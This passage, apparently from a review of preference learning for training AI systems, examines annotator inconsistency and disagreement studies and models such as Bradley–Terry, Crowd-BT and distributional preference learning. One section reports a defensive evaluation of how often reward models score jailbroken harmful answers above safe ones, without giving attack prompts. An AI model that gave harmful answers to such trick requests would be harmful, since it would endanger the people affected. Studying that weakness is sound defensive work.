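The sizes of the answers can still conflict. In Sempere's example, a user valued document B at about 50 times document A, and document C at 100 times B. Those answers imply that C is worth 5,000 times as much as A, but the user's direct comparison gave only 1,000. HodgeRank would spread this fivefold discrepancy evenly over the logarithms of the three answers, changing them to about 29, 58 and 1,710. An earlier run with the same items gave fairly different ratios, and Sempere suggests repeating the exercise with the same person to see how noisy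 the estimates are.

Sempere warns that a simple average of several people's ratios may be very sensitive to the reference point. Suppose one person considers grant X ten times as valuable as grant Y, and another considers it a tenth as valuable. The average ratio makes X about five times as valuable as Y. But if X is the unit of comparison instead of Y, the same calculation makes Y about five times as valuable as X. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this and gives the two grants equal value.

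In a 2022 follow-up, six researchers from the effective altruism community each spent an hour or two comparing 15 research documents. Their estimates varied widely, and even the same researcher often gave different values when a similar comparison came up in another form. Although they evaluate research for a living, the detail their answers gave beyond a simple choice was partly noise.

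## Studies of disagreement between annotators and within one annotator

Most large comparison datasets contain only one answer from each person to each question, as does Freedman and colleagues' smaller dataset on kidney patients. Two later studies asked the same people to compare the same pairs of kidney patients many times.

### The same pair, twenty times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants did up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the final analysis, these six pairs appeared twice per session, so participants who completed all ten sessions answered each one 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients left and right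 and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

Three of the six pairs were easy. In one, over 99% of answers favoured the first patient, who would gain 20 years of life rather than 5, had more elderly dependents and had waited longer. The other three pairs were hard. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. The answers split 53 to 47.

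For each pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability as the share of their answers that match their more frequent choice, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. Stability averaged at least 99% on each easy pair and about 86 to 88% on the hard ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

A stability of 86% doesn't mean that a second answer matches the first 86% of the time. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time gives two different answers 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. The average over everyone is a little lower, because some people never changed and others changed a lot. The published averages and standard deviations imply roughly these rates for the hard pairs:

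| Hard pair | Split of all answers | Average stability | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63–37 | 85.8% | 47% | 21% |
| 2 | 53–47 | 86.4% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 72–28 | 87.9% | 40% | 18% |

The rule that separates noise from persistent disagreement implies that most of the near-even split on the second pair comes from people who fairly reliably favour different patients. Asking each of them more times would not make them agree.

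Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. Average stability over all six pairs was 93.1%, and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. On the second hard pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they made it again. Mouse slips are also an unlikely explanation, because a window asked people to confirm every choice and they went back to the choice on fewer than 2% of the repeated questions.

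A person's answers were less stable when the two patients were closer by that person's own standards. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one weight per feature to each person's answers. On the hard pairs, the gap between the two patients' fitted utilities correlated with stability at 0.43, as the model predicts. The number of features that differed mattered much less. One easy pair differed in all five features, as the hard pairs did, and its stability was still 99%. Researchers learn the most about how someone trades one feature against another from near-ties, where a single answer is also least reliable.

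To test whether people changed their overall way of deciding, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person made the same choice on an average of 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement arises because each model is fitted to only about 60 answers, so the researchers also simulated an annotator who always applied one fixed rule. Models of that annotator agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change their decision-making between sessions. But the simulated annotator never wavered, so a real person with fixed weights who wavers on close calls would also produce models that agree less than 88.6% of the time.

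Models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, about six percentage points less than two models of the same person. The researchers call this small gap surprising, but they fitted each model in the between-person comparison to all of one person's sessions. This gave it up to ten times as many answers as the same-person models had and made it less noisy. The repeated questions allow a fairer comparison and show a much larger difference. On the second hard pair, people disagreed with one another about two and a half times as often as they disagreed with themselves.

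The study was small, its participants were mostly in the United States, and none of them had a stake in the result. Of the 82 people who started, 29 answered everything. The 52 who stayed long enough to be counted may be more careful than typical annotators, in which case the 20% figure would be too low for the rest.

### Wavering or changing one's mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with more people and eight patient features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and 132 completed all five. Each session again had six repeated pairs, each shown twice.

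The researchers designed these pairs to range from lopsided to balanced. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were roughly equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often on the lopsided pairs.

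People also changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar fitted utilities, when they weighed many features, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not "just random noise". The link with similar utilities doesn't support that conclusion, since random noise around fixed utilities would also cause more changes when the utilities are close.

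The timing of the changes is better evidence of whether people's preferences drift or merely waver. If people merely waver, their answers should differ no more after a week than after two days. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, so any drift over these few days was slight. Even people who completed all five sessions took only about eight days on average, which is too short to observe slow changes of mind.

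Averages might hide large changes in a few people, so the researchers divided people by whether their answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied more on their most important features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features, whose importance shifted a lot between sessions. The researchers measured this shift with a running total of squared changes. This total can't fall, so its rise over the sessions isn't evidence of drift, although a faster rise in one group than in another could be. But models fitted to 60 inconsistent answers would also give different weights each time, even if the person's real priorities stayed the same.

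Someone who considers eight features at the start of the task and only two by the end may be tired, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out during the task what matters to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't settle which explanation is right and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

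The instability also made people harder to predict. For each person, the researchers trained a neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. It was wrong 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because if someone chooses one patient in a pair 80% of the time, even the best prediction will be wrong 20% of the time. A single language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors in every group than the individual models did.

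For the people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session also predicted later answers less well as time went on. This was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. Either changing preferences or growing carelessness would produce this result. Each repeated pair appeared twice in every session, so these explanations can be tested more directly. If people only waver, they should change their answers as often within a session as between sessions. If their preferences drift, they should change their answers more often between sessions. If they become careless, they should change their answers within a session more often towards the end of the study.

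### Different scores for the same words

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that looked almost random. He concluded that these people had no opinion to report. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the data used to train AI systems contain many non-attitudes. They looked at two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, participants talk with AI systems and score the answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rate from 0 to 100 how harmful requests to an AI system are.

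Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. They chose the 15-point threshold themselves, and it is roughly one standard deviation of the score differences.

Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The search in PRISM matched requests, so the AI system's answers could differ, and they were the same in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. People do not contradict themselves by giving different answers different scores. In an appendix that tests other thresholds, the inconsistency rate for PRISM is about 55% across a far larger set of pairs, so the result depends heavily on which items count as comparable.

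In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs the two requests are for different things. In one pair, for example, one request is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details it keeps about pupils. In 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, the annotator scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The study's stricter count leaves 78 inconsistent observations, or 11.6%. In 47 of these, the scores for equivalent requests were more than 30 points apart, and in the other 31 the annotator scored the worse request more than 15 points lower.

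Scores for the equivalent requests were unstable in two ways. One pair consists of two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, written in different technical language. One annotator scored the two versions 100 and 0, and the averages over all annotators were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted scores in one direction. Another pair consists of two differently worded requests for ways to find security flaws in an app. For this pair, 22% of annotators gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. Averaging over many annotators removes the instability in the app scores but not the effect of wording on the reactor scores.

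#### Why the scores changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator gave different scores to identical answers from the same AI system to the same request. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences that the annotator constructed while answering, four as confusion about the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another was asked to score a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive, and gave it 87 and then 54.

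These cases can't show how common such changes are, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings, so they classified every greeting as a non-attitude. The researchers matched the request, the answer and the AI system, but apparently not the rest of the conversation, and a cheerful greeting might deserve a different score if the person had already said hello twice.

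Annotators may have been inconsistent because they weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and the content, which carelessness alone would not explain. The first reply has some force, though a person can pass a check and lose interest ten questions later. The second fits the reactor requests better than the greetings, which are the sort of item people score without thinking. The kidney study provides stronger evidence against inattention, because its participants confirmed each choice and took longer over answers that differed from their usual one.

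#### Removing the inconsistent annotators

In the study, removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. A request counts as "harmful" if most people scored it above 50. The more inconsistent half of annotators also gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. If that is right, inconsistent annotators add noise and also make requests look safer than consistent annotators think they are.

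The measure of inconsistency behind these results groups requests by type of harm, such as privacy, and divides the variance of a person's scores within a type by the variance in random groups of that person's scores. Unlike the measures above, it doesn't use repeated items. An annotator who scores a harmless privacy question at 5 and a dangerous one at 95 therefore looks inconsistent on privacy, even if they would give the same scores next week, while someone who scores every privacy question at 90 looks consistent. Removing annotators who make such distinctions could raise the average without making the verdicts more accurate.

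Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five people drawn from half of the annotators and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from all of them. The verdict changed on 17 requests when the panels came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Removing half of the annotators at random would also change some verdicts. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

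None of these percentages carries over directly to pairwise choices, for which the kidney studies are a better guide. An annotator who scores two answers at 80 and 70 on Monday, and at 60 and 50 on Friday, has changed both scores by 20 points but would still choose the same answer. If two scores are close, a change of less than the 15-point threshold in either one could reverse the choice.

### Experts and crowdworkers

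Measuring disagreement between people requires a dataset with several answers to the same question and a record of who gave each one. MultiPref, a dataset from 2024, has both. It contains judgments from two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts on each of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six AI systems. Its creators assumed that annotators within a group do not vary. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons.

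When the two experts disagree on half of the comparisons, the expert "majority" often depends on the rule for breaking ties. Jha's main analysis avoids this by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. The results were similar on 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, another test of AI systems, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

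Jha attributes this to hiring one group instead of the other, but some or all of it could be ordinary inconsistency within annotators. Suppose all four annotators come from a single group and each independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. Two of them will agree on the better answer 64% of the time and on the worse one 4% of the time. When the members of each pair agree with each other, the two pairs will pick opposite winners 11% of the time, slightly more often than the experts and crowdworkers did. A better test of expertise would be whether experts disagree with crowdworkers more often than with each other.

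Jha had three AI models judge the same comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The groups may prefer different things, or one group's labels may contain more errors. Either way, how often an AI judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans provided the labels.

#### Why the ranking stayed the same

Despite this disagreement, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the six AI systems in the same order. Each system's rank depends on its average result over thousands of comparisons, and reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If switching from one group's labels to the other's reverses nine comparisons in a hundred, five against a system and four in its favour, the system's win rate falls by one percentage point.

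Switching groups changed the six systems' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring systems trade places if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so neighbours less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping. A longer ranking usually has smaller gaps and more neighbours that could swap. Spreading more systems evenly over the same range of win rates gives these estimates:

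| Systems in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | over 99.9% |

Jha trusts these estimates partly because the 28% for six systems matches a separate calculation that repeatedly resampled the actual comparisons. The match is probably a coincidence, because the real systems aren't evenly spaced. By Jha's formula, one pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, which is already more than the 28% for the whole ranking. With all five real gaps, the formula gives roughly 60%. The exact chances for longer rankings are therefore doubtful, but the reason for expecting more swaps in them still holds.

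Two groups of annotators can rank systems similarly and still produce different reward models, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons. Suppose experts prefer cautious answers to medical questions and crowdworkers prefer confident ones, but the groups also disagree about poetry in a way that favors the opposite systems. Each system's overall win rate might hardly change between the groups, but an AI system trained with the experts' reward model would give different medical advice from one trained with the crowdworkers'.

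### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why annotators disagreed in two datasets of AI answers. The researchers listed the causes they found in 100 disputed comparisons from each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more from each to check that they agreed on how to apply the list. Annotators often disagreed about how long an answer should be and how to organise it. They also disagreed when the answers suited users with different backgrounds or goals, when the choice was a matter of taste, and when the AI system refused a request.

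Average preferences about answer length can hide disagreement. Earlier research found that annotators tend to favour longer answers, but *Diverging Preferences* adds that individuals often differ in how much detail they want. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices could score longer answers higher even for people who dislike them.

The causes also need different remedies. If one answer to "How do vaccines work?" is written for a nurse and another for a ten-year-old, annotators may disagree about which is better only because they imagine different readers, so stating who asked might remove the disagreement. That won't settle whether a poem should rhyme, because that disagreement comes from the annotators' own tastes. Disagreements about refusals are partly about what rule an AI system should follow, as with the people who told researchers that a self-driving car should ignore age. Annotators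 also disagreed about which of two refusals was better, so a developer can't settle these disagreements just by deciding which requests to refuse.

Annotators can also appear to agree because nobody gave them the choice that would divide them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that AI systems can't learn certain preferences from comparisons collected in existing ways, and in response introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from several countries. The "monoculture" of the title is the similarity of AI systems' answers. Suppose annotators in one country want blunt criticism of their writing and annotators in another want tact. If both answers in every comparison are tactful, the two groups may make identical choices, and no amount of such data will reveal the difference. Ge and colleagues' result about recovering the weights on features has the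 same basis.

A low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret without knowing which options annotators were shown and who the annotators were. PluriHarms, for example, has only English requests and only annotators in the United States, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would consider the same requests harmful. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, after which someone still has to decide which ones an AI system should act on.

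### What a dataset loses without identities, repeats and ties

Many public datasets reduce each comparison to a question, two answers and the preferred answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three sources into 1.3 million records of this form, all about questions that need long answers. By far the largest source infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It treats one comment as better than another if the comment has a higher score despite being posted later. The scores add up votes from people who may have read only one of the two comments, so possibly nobody compared them. People may also have voted for a comment because it was funny.

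Without annotator identities, a researcher can't tell whether twenty answers came from one person or from twenty people, which makes results look more precise than they are. The second hard kidney pair received up to 1,040 answers from 52 people. If those answers were independent, the 53% share for the first patient would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Because each person tends to repeat their choice, the real standard error is about 5.4 points. A researcher with only the anonymous answers might mistake a small difference between two such surveys for a real one.

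To compare groups of annotators, Jha needed datasets that record who gave each score and have more than one person score the same answer. He could use only two of the four datasets he examined. PRISM records who gave each score, but each conversation has only one participant, so no two people score the same answer. HelpSteer2, another dataset for training reward models, provides combined scores without identities.

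Ties deserve more attention than they usually get. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, and 60 call them equally good, 30 prefer the first and 10 prefer the second. Dropping the ties leaves a 75% preference for the first answer, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a utility gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives 60% and a gap of 0.41. A reward model trained without the ties would learn a strong preference between two answers that most annotators called equally good.

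The results from MultiPref depend on such choices. When Jha used all 10,461 comparisons and tried different rules for resolving split votes, the share on which experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. Most rules left the ranking of the six systems unchanged, but one rule changed the positions of four systems.

The kidney studies offered no tie option, so some changed answers may have come from people who found the two patients equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves would care which of them was chosen. If annotators are truly indifferent, a hospital might reasonably draw lots, but it can't identify those cases if the data record only which patient each annotator picked.

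Showing annotators some items twice would cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If people changed 20% of their answers, 500 repeats would be enough to estimate the overall rate of changed answers with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

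## Tests of methods that model context and annotators

A developer who records which annotator gave each answer, and about which context, can use that information instead of pooling all the answers. The model can weight each annotator, take a description of the context as an input, or sort annotators into groups. Other methods try to work without this information by giving each outcome a distribution of utilities or by adding a component that allows cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

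### Weighting annotators by reliability

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, gives each annotator k a number η_k between 0 and 1. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A over B, annotator k chooses A with probability

η_k · p + (1 − η_k) · (1 − p).

An annotator with an η of 1 is reliable, one with an η of 0.5 answers at random, and one with an η of 0 reverses every answer. The procedure estimates the utilities and the η's together, so it needs a record of who gave each answer. It also has to assume that most annotators are reliable, because reversing the utilities and replacing every η by 1 − η gives the same probabilities.

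This works when the outcomes have a correct order and some annotators are careless. But in the earlier example, seven annotators in ten always choose the longer life (A) and three always choose freedom from pain (B). The best fit gives the seven an η of 1 and the three an η of 0, so every B from the three counts as a reversed A. The model then treats A as certainly better, even though 30% of the answers were B.

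Real minorities agree with everyone else about most things, so they tend to look careless rather than perverse. An annotator who agrees with a nearly unanimous majority on 80 questions and disagrees with it on 20 questions about pain gets an η of about 0.8. Each of that annotator's answers can change the odds that A is better by a factor of at most 4, compared with 19 for an annotator with an η of 0.95. This discount also applies to the answers about pain, even though the annotator didn't give them carelessly.

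*Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, models carelessness differently. It assumes that all annotators have the same utilities, but that the log-odds of annotator k choosing A over B are β_k · (u_A − u_B), where a larger β_k means more consistent choices. If one annotator chooses A 70% of the time and another 85%, the second β is about twice the first. Only the ratios between βs can be learned, because doubling every β and halving every utility gives the same choice probabilities. The algorithm needs no separate calibration questions, and agents did better with its utilities as rewards than with utilities fitted by assuming that all annotators are equally rational. But an annotator who is just as careful and cares half as much about the difference between A and B also gets half the β. And if β can't be negative, an annotator who always chooses B when the others prefer A gets a β of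 zero, so the fit ignores their choices.

Repeating questions would help distinguish careless annotators from those with a minority view, who mostly don't contradict themselves. Both models treat an annotator's errors as independent across answers, so they can't represent someone who consistently disagrees with the majority on only one subject.

### Separating taste from error

Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, give each annotator a utility function made of a shared part and a personal part:

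u(outcome, person) = t(outcome) + Σ_c v_c(outcome) · w_c(person).

Here t is the consensus, each v_c is a pattern of taste, and w_c is how strongly a person shares that pattern. In the patient example, t could represent how much most people value extra years, and one v_c could score outcomes by freedom from pain, with a large w_c for only some annotators. The model uses Gaussian processes, which assume that similar items have similar values, to predict utilities for items that nobody compared.

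The personal part can also improve the estimate of the consensus. If the only annotators who judged an argument for school uniforms were opponents of uniforms, a pooled fit would score the argument too low. The new model can estimate those annotators' leaning from their other answers and correct for it.

Simpson and Gurevych first tested the model on sushi preferences. Each person in the data had ranked ten kinds of sushi, and the researchers turned the rankings into pairwise comparisons. The table gives the share of a person's held-out pairs that each method predicted correctly.

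| Data | One utility function for everyone | A separate one for each person | Shared and personal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 5 pairs each | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 100 people, 20 pairs each | 65% | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 people, 10 pairs each | 65% | 75% | 76% |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer using a single utility function for everyone. Sharing information between people helps mainly when each has given very few answers. In the largest dataset, separate models for each person ranked the sushi slightly better than models that shared information, though they predicted slightly fewer pairs correctly. Adding each person's region, age group and gender didn't help, except perhaps in the smallest dataset, so these details were a poor substitute for the person's answers. The test is also easier than one on most real data, because pairs taken from a ranking never contradict each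 other.

A second test used 1,442 crowdworkers' judgments of which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing. The arguments in the test were new to the model, though it had trained on arguments for the opposite side of the same topic. The model predicted the consensus correctly for 79% of pairs, compared with 77% for a single utility function and 75% for a method based on Crowd-BT. For individual workers' answers, accuracy was 72%, 71% and 69%. The Crowd-BT method, which treats disagreement as error, thus did slightly worse than the single utility function, which ignores who answered. Part of that gap may be because Crowd-BT can't score new arguments by itself, so Simpson and Gurevych had to add a second model to do that.

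### Putting the situation into the model

If the data include the patient's age and family, the learning procedure can use them. Age and family have to change the weights of other features, because a term that depends only on the patient cancels out of every comparison. The two patients' utilities from earlier were 2.22, 1.38 and 0 for the parent of 35, and 0.6, 1.0 and 0 for the 88-year-old. With pain as a yes-or-no feature, a year of life adds 0.69 for the parent and 0.50 for the 88-year-old, and pain subtracts 0.54 for the parent and 1.40 for the 88-year-old. One model can fit both patients if its weights for years of life and pain depend on age.

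Knowing which situation each answer is about also lets a researcher correct for an unrepresentative mix of questions. The pooled answers favoured A over B by 55% to 45% because half were about each patient. If nine in ten patients at a hospital are like the 88-year-old, the same answers imply that annotators would choose A only 43% of the time (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40%). The researcher doesn't need to collect more comparisons, as long as the percentages within each situation still hold.

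The drawback is that each situation gets few answers. Five yes-or-no facts about a patient make 32 situations, and 300 answers for each would require 9,600 in total. A model can use fewer answers if it assumes that each fact has a separate effect, but then it will miss interactions, such as an effect of having children that depends on age.

Silviu Pitis and colleagues applied the idea to AI answers in 2024. They split the judgment into two steps: determining the context that the request leaves unspecified, then comparing the answers in that context. To test the second step, they built pairs of answers whose order reverses when the stated criterion or scenario changes. A model that ignores the context can get only half of these questions right. Existing models did better with the context than without it but didn't take full account of it. A reward model that the researchers trained to judge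 answers in context did better on the tested datasets than the general-purpose models GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.

Such a model still needs someone to supply the context. In 2025, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a reward model that first generates principles for judging answers to a request and then applies them. People no longer have to supply the context, but the model has to infer what matters. If the request mentions only "a patient", the model may generate principles that are sensible for a different patient from the one in question.

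### When the pair decides which features count

Sometimes the relevant context for judging an item is the item it is compared with. In 2020, Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano proposed a model in which people compare two items using only the features that stand out for that pair. The feature weights are the same for every pair, but a selection rule determines which of them are used in each comparison.

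This can produce a loop from one set of weights. The earlier example had outcomes X (36 months of life, pain one day a week), Y (38 months, two days) and Z (40 months, three days). Suppose each month adds 0.75 to an outcome's utility, each weekly day of pain subtracts 1, and people notice a difference in months only when it is more than two. The log-odds are then 1 for X over Y, 1 for Y over Z, and 2 − 3 = −1 for X over Z. People therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each 73% of the time.

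Bower and Balzano treat the ranking by utility over all the features as the true one, which here is Z, Y, X. This ranking reverses the majority choice on two of the three pairs. Using it is reasonable if people overlook the extra months by mistake, but not if they think two months don't matter. The researcher must also specify the selection rule in advance, and the wrong rule gives the wrong weights. The model performed well on comparisons of shoes and on judgments of how compactly American legislative districts are shaped, where a few visible features could plausibly dominate.

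Karlson Pfannschmidt and colleagues used neural networks to learn how the other available options influence a choice. In one of their designs, an option's score is its own utility plus the average of a second function, which is applied to the option paired with each of its rivals. This design can represent decoy and compromise effects, but learning them requires choices from menus of different sizes. If the data contained only pairwise choices, the second function could reproduce any set of choice percentages, including those in which preferences form a loop, so a good fit would not be evidence that people have a utility function.

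### A spread of utilities for each outcome

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced alongside their theorem about Borda scores, needs neither annotator identities nor a record of the situation. It gives each outcome a distribution of utilities instead of one number. In the simpler version, outcome a has a mean μ_a and a spread σ_a, and

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ).

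This is Thurstone's model with uncorrelated impressions, except that a neural network estimates both numbers from the text. A second version, called categorical, estimates the probability of each of several evenly spaced utility values.

The spread shows up as unusually flat win rates. Suppose one rival has a mean of 0, another a mean of 4, and both have a spread of 1. An outcome with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 beats the weak rival 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. With the same mean and a spread of 5, it would beat them 65% and 35% of the time. From many such comparisons the procedure can estimate what it calls r², the share of all variation in utility that the visible outcomes explain:

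r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²).

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot answers. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The explained share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two pooled, although the model had no information that the pooled data mixed two kinds of judgment. The drop is good evidence that the method can detect a large hidden context. But the categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three sets, so its score for the harmlessness data alone matched the simpler version's score for the pooled data. A developer with one pooled dataset, and nothing to compare it with, couldn't conclude much from a score of 0.53.

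They then used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they checked whether a utility function scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also checked how often the function picked the more helpful answer to harmless requests. "Low end" means ranking answers by the utility each would exceed 99% of the time.

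| Trained on | Method | Favours the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and spread, ranked by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
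| Both | Categorical, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result roughly halved the standard model's rate, from 25.1% to 13.4%, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. All of that gain came from the caution, because the categorical version did worse than the standard model when it ranked answers by their mean utility. The test is now dated, since it used jailbreaks from 2023. It also scored only pairs of existing answers, without training a chatbot on any of these utility functions.

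Preferring the low end is sensible when annotators disagree because some noticed a danger, but it can do harm when they disagree because they have different needs. In the Pell Grant example, showing the information has an average utility of 2 and a spread of 4, because it is worth 10 to a fifth of students and nothing to the rest. Hiding it has an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.4. Even a model with the correct values for all four numbers would hide the information, because it would put the low end at −7.3 for showing it and −0.1 for hiding it. The −7.3 comes from assuming a bell curve, although no student in the example has a negative utility for either option.

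Another weakness of the model is that it draws the two utilities in a comparison independently. If half of all annotators love an answer and half hate it, nearly everyone would still choose it over a copy with one typing error. But if each utility has a spread of 5 and the means differ only slightly, the model predicts a nearly even split. Thurstone's full formula can handle such pairs because it includes the correlation between the two utilities. The spread also combines annotators' wavering, their lasting disagreements and their indifference.

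MixDPO (2026) learns how sensitivity to differences in utility varies across the population, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). If all the sensitivities are positive, such a model can represent some people as having stronger preferences than others, but it still predicts that everyone tends to prefer the same outcome in each pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* fits its own scale and doesn't claim that this scale measures annotators' errors.

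### Sorting annotators into groups

A mixture model assumes that annotators fall into a few groups, each with its own utility function. The usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, starts from a guess at each group's utilities. It then alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and refitting each group's utilities with annotators weighted by those probabilities.

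Suppose one group chooses the longer life 90% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time. A member of the first group would answer long, long, short with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and a member of the second would do so with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The first step therefore puts someone who gives these answers in the first group with a probability of 72%. An and Du describe versions for AI training that then train either a separate system for each group or one system that takes the group as an input. They compare this to moving from an election with a single winner to one with several.

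The reliability of the groups depends on what each annotator was asked. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues proved that pairwise choices can't in general identify hidden types of annotator if each annotator makes a limited number of them, even with unlimited annotators, but that rankings of three or more options can. In the patient example, two different pools of annotators produced the same three percentages (70, 80 and 60), but 60% of the first pool and 50% of the second would rank the outcomes A, B, C. Asking each annotator to rank all three outcomes would reveal this difference.

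Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, summarise the result as saying that rankings of three or more options are necessary. That is too strong without further conditions. Let q be a person's probability of choosing A over B. If each person answers the question n times, the data determine only the averages of q, q² and so on up to qⁿ across people. No finite n is enough to recover the distribution of q if that distribution can take any form. But if people fall into two groups, each with its own value of q, there are only three unknowns, the size of one group and the two values of q, so three independent answers per person are enough. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can suffice under a different restriction, that utilities are weighted sums of features.

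Rankings of three outcomes don't remove the need for assumptions either. If three groups of people rank three outcomes with some random error, a researcher has to estimate eight numbers, which are two utility gaps for each group and two group shares. The frequencies of the six possible rankings give only five independent equations, because they add up to 1. The researcher has to connect the outcomes through features or use more outcomes. Showing people a third outcome can also change how they choose between the other two.

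*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation follows the Borda score, as a pooled utility function does. Training an AI system directly on the choices, without first fitting a reward model, therefore doesn't avoid the problem with pooling.

### A utility function for each person
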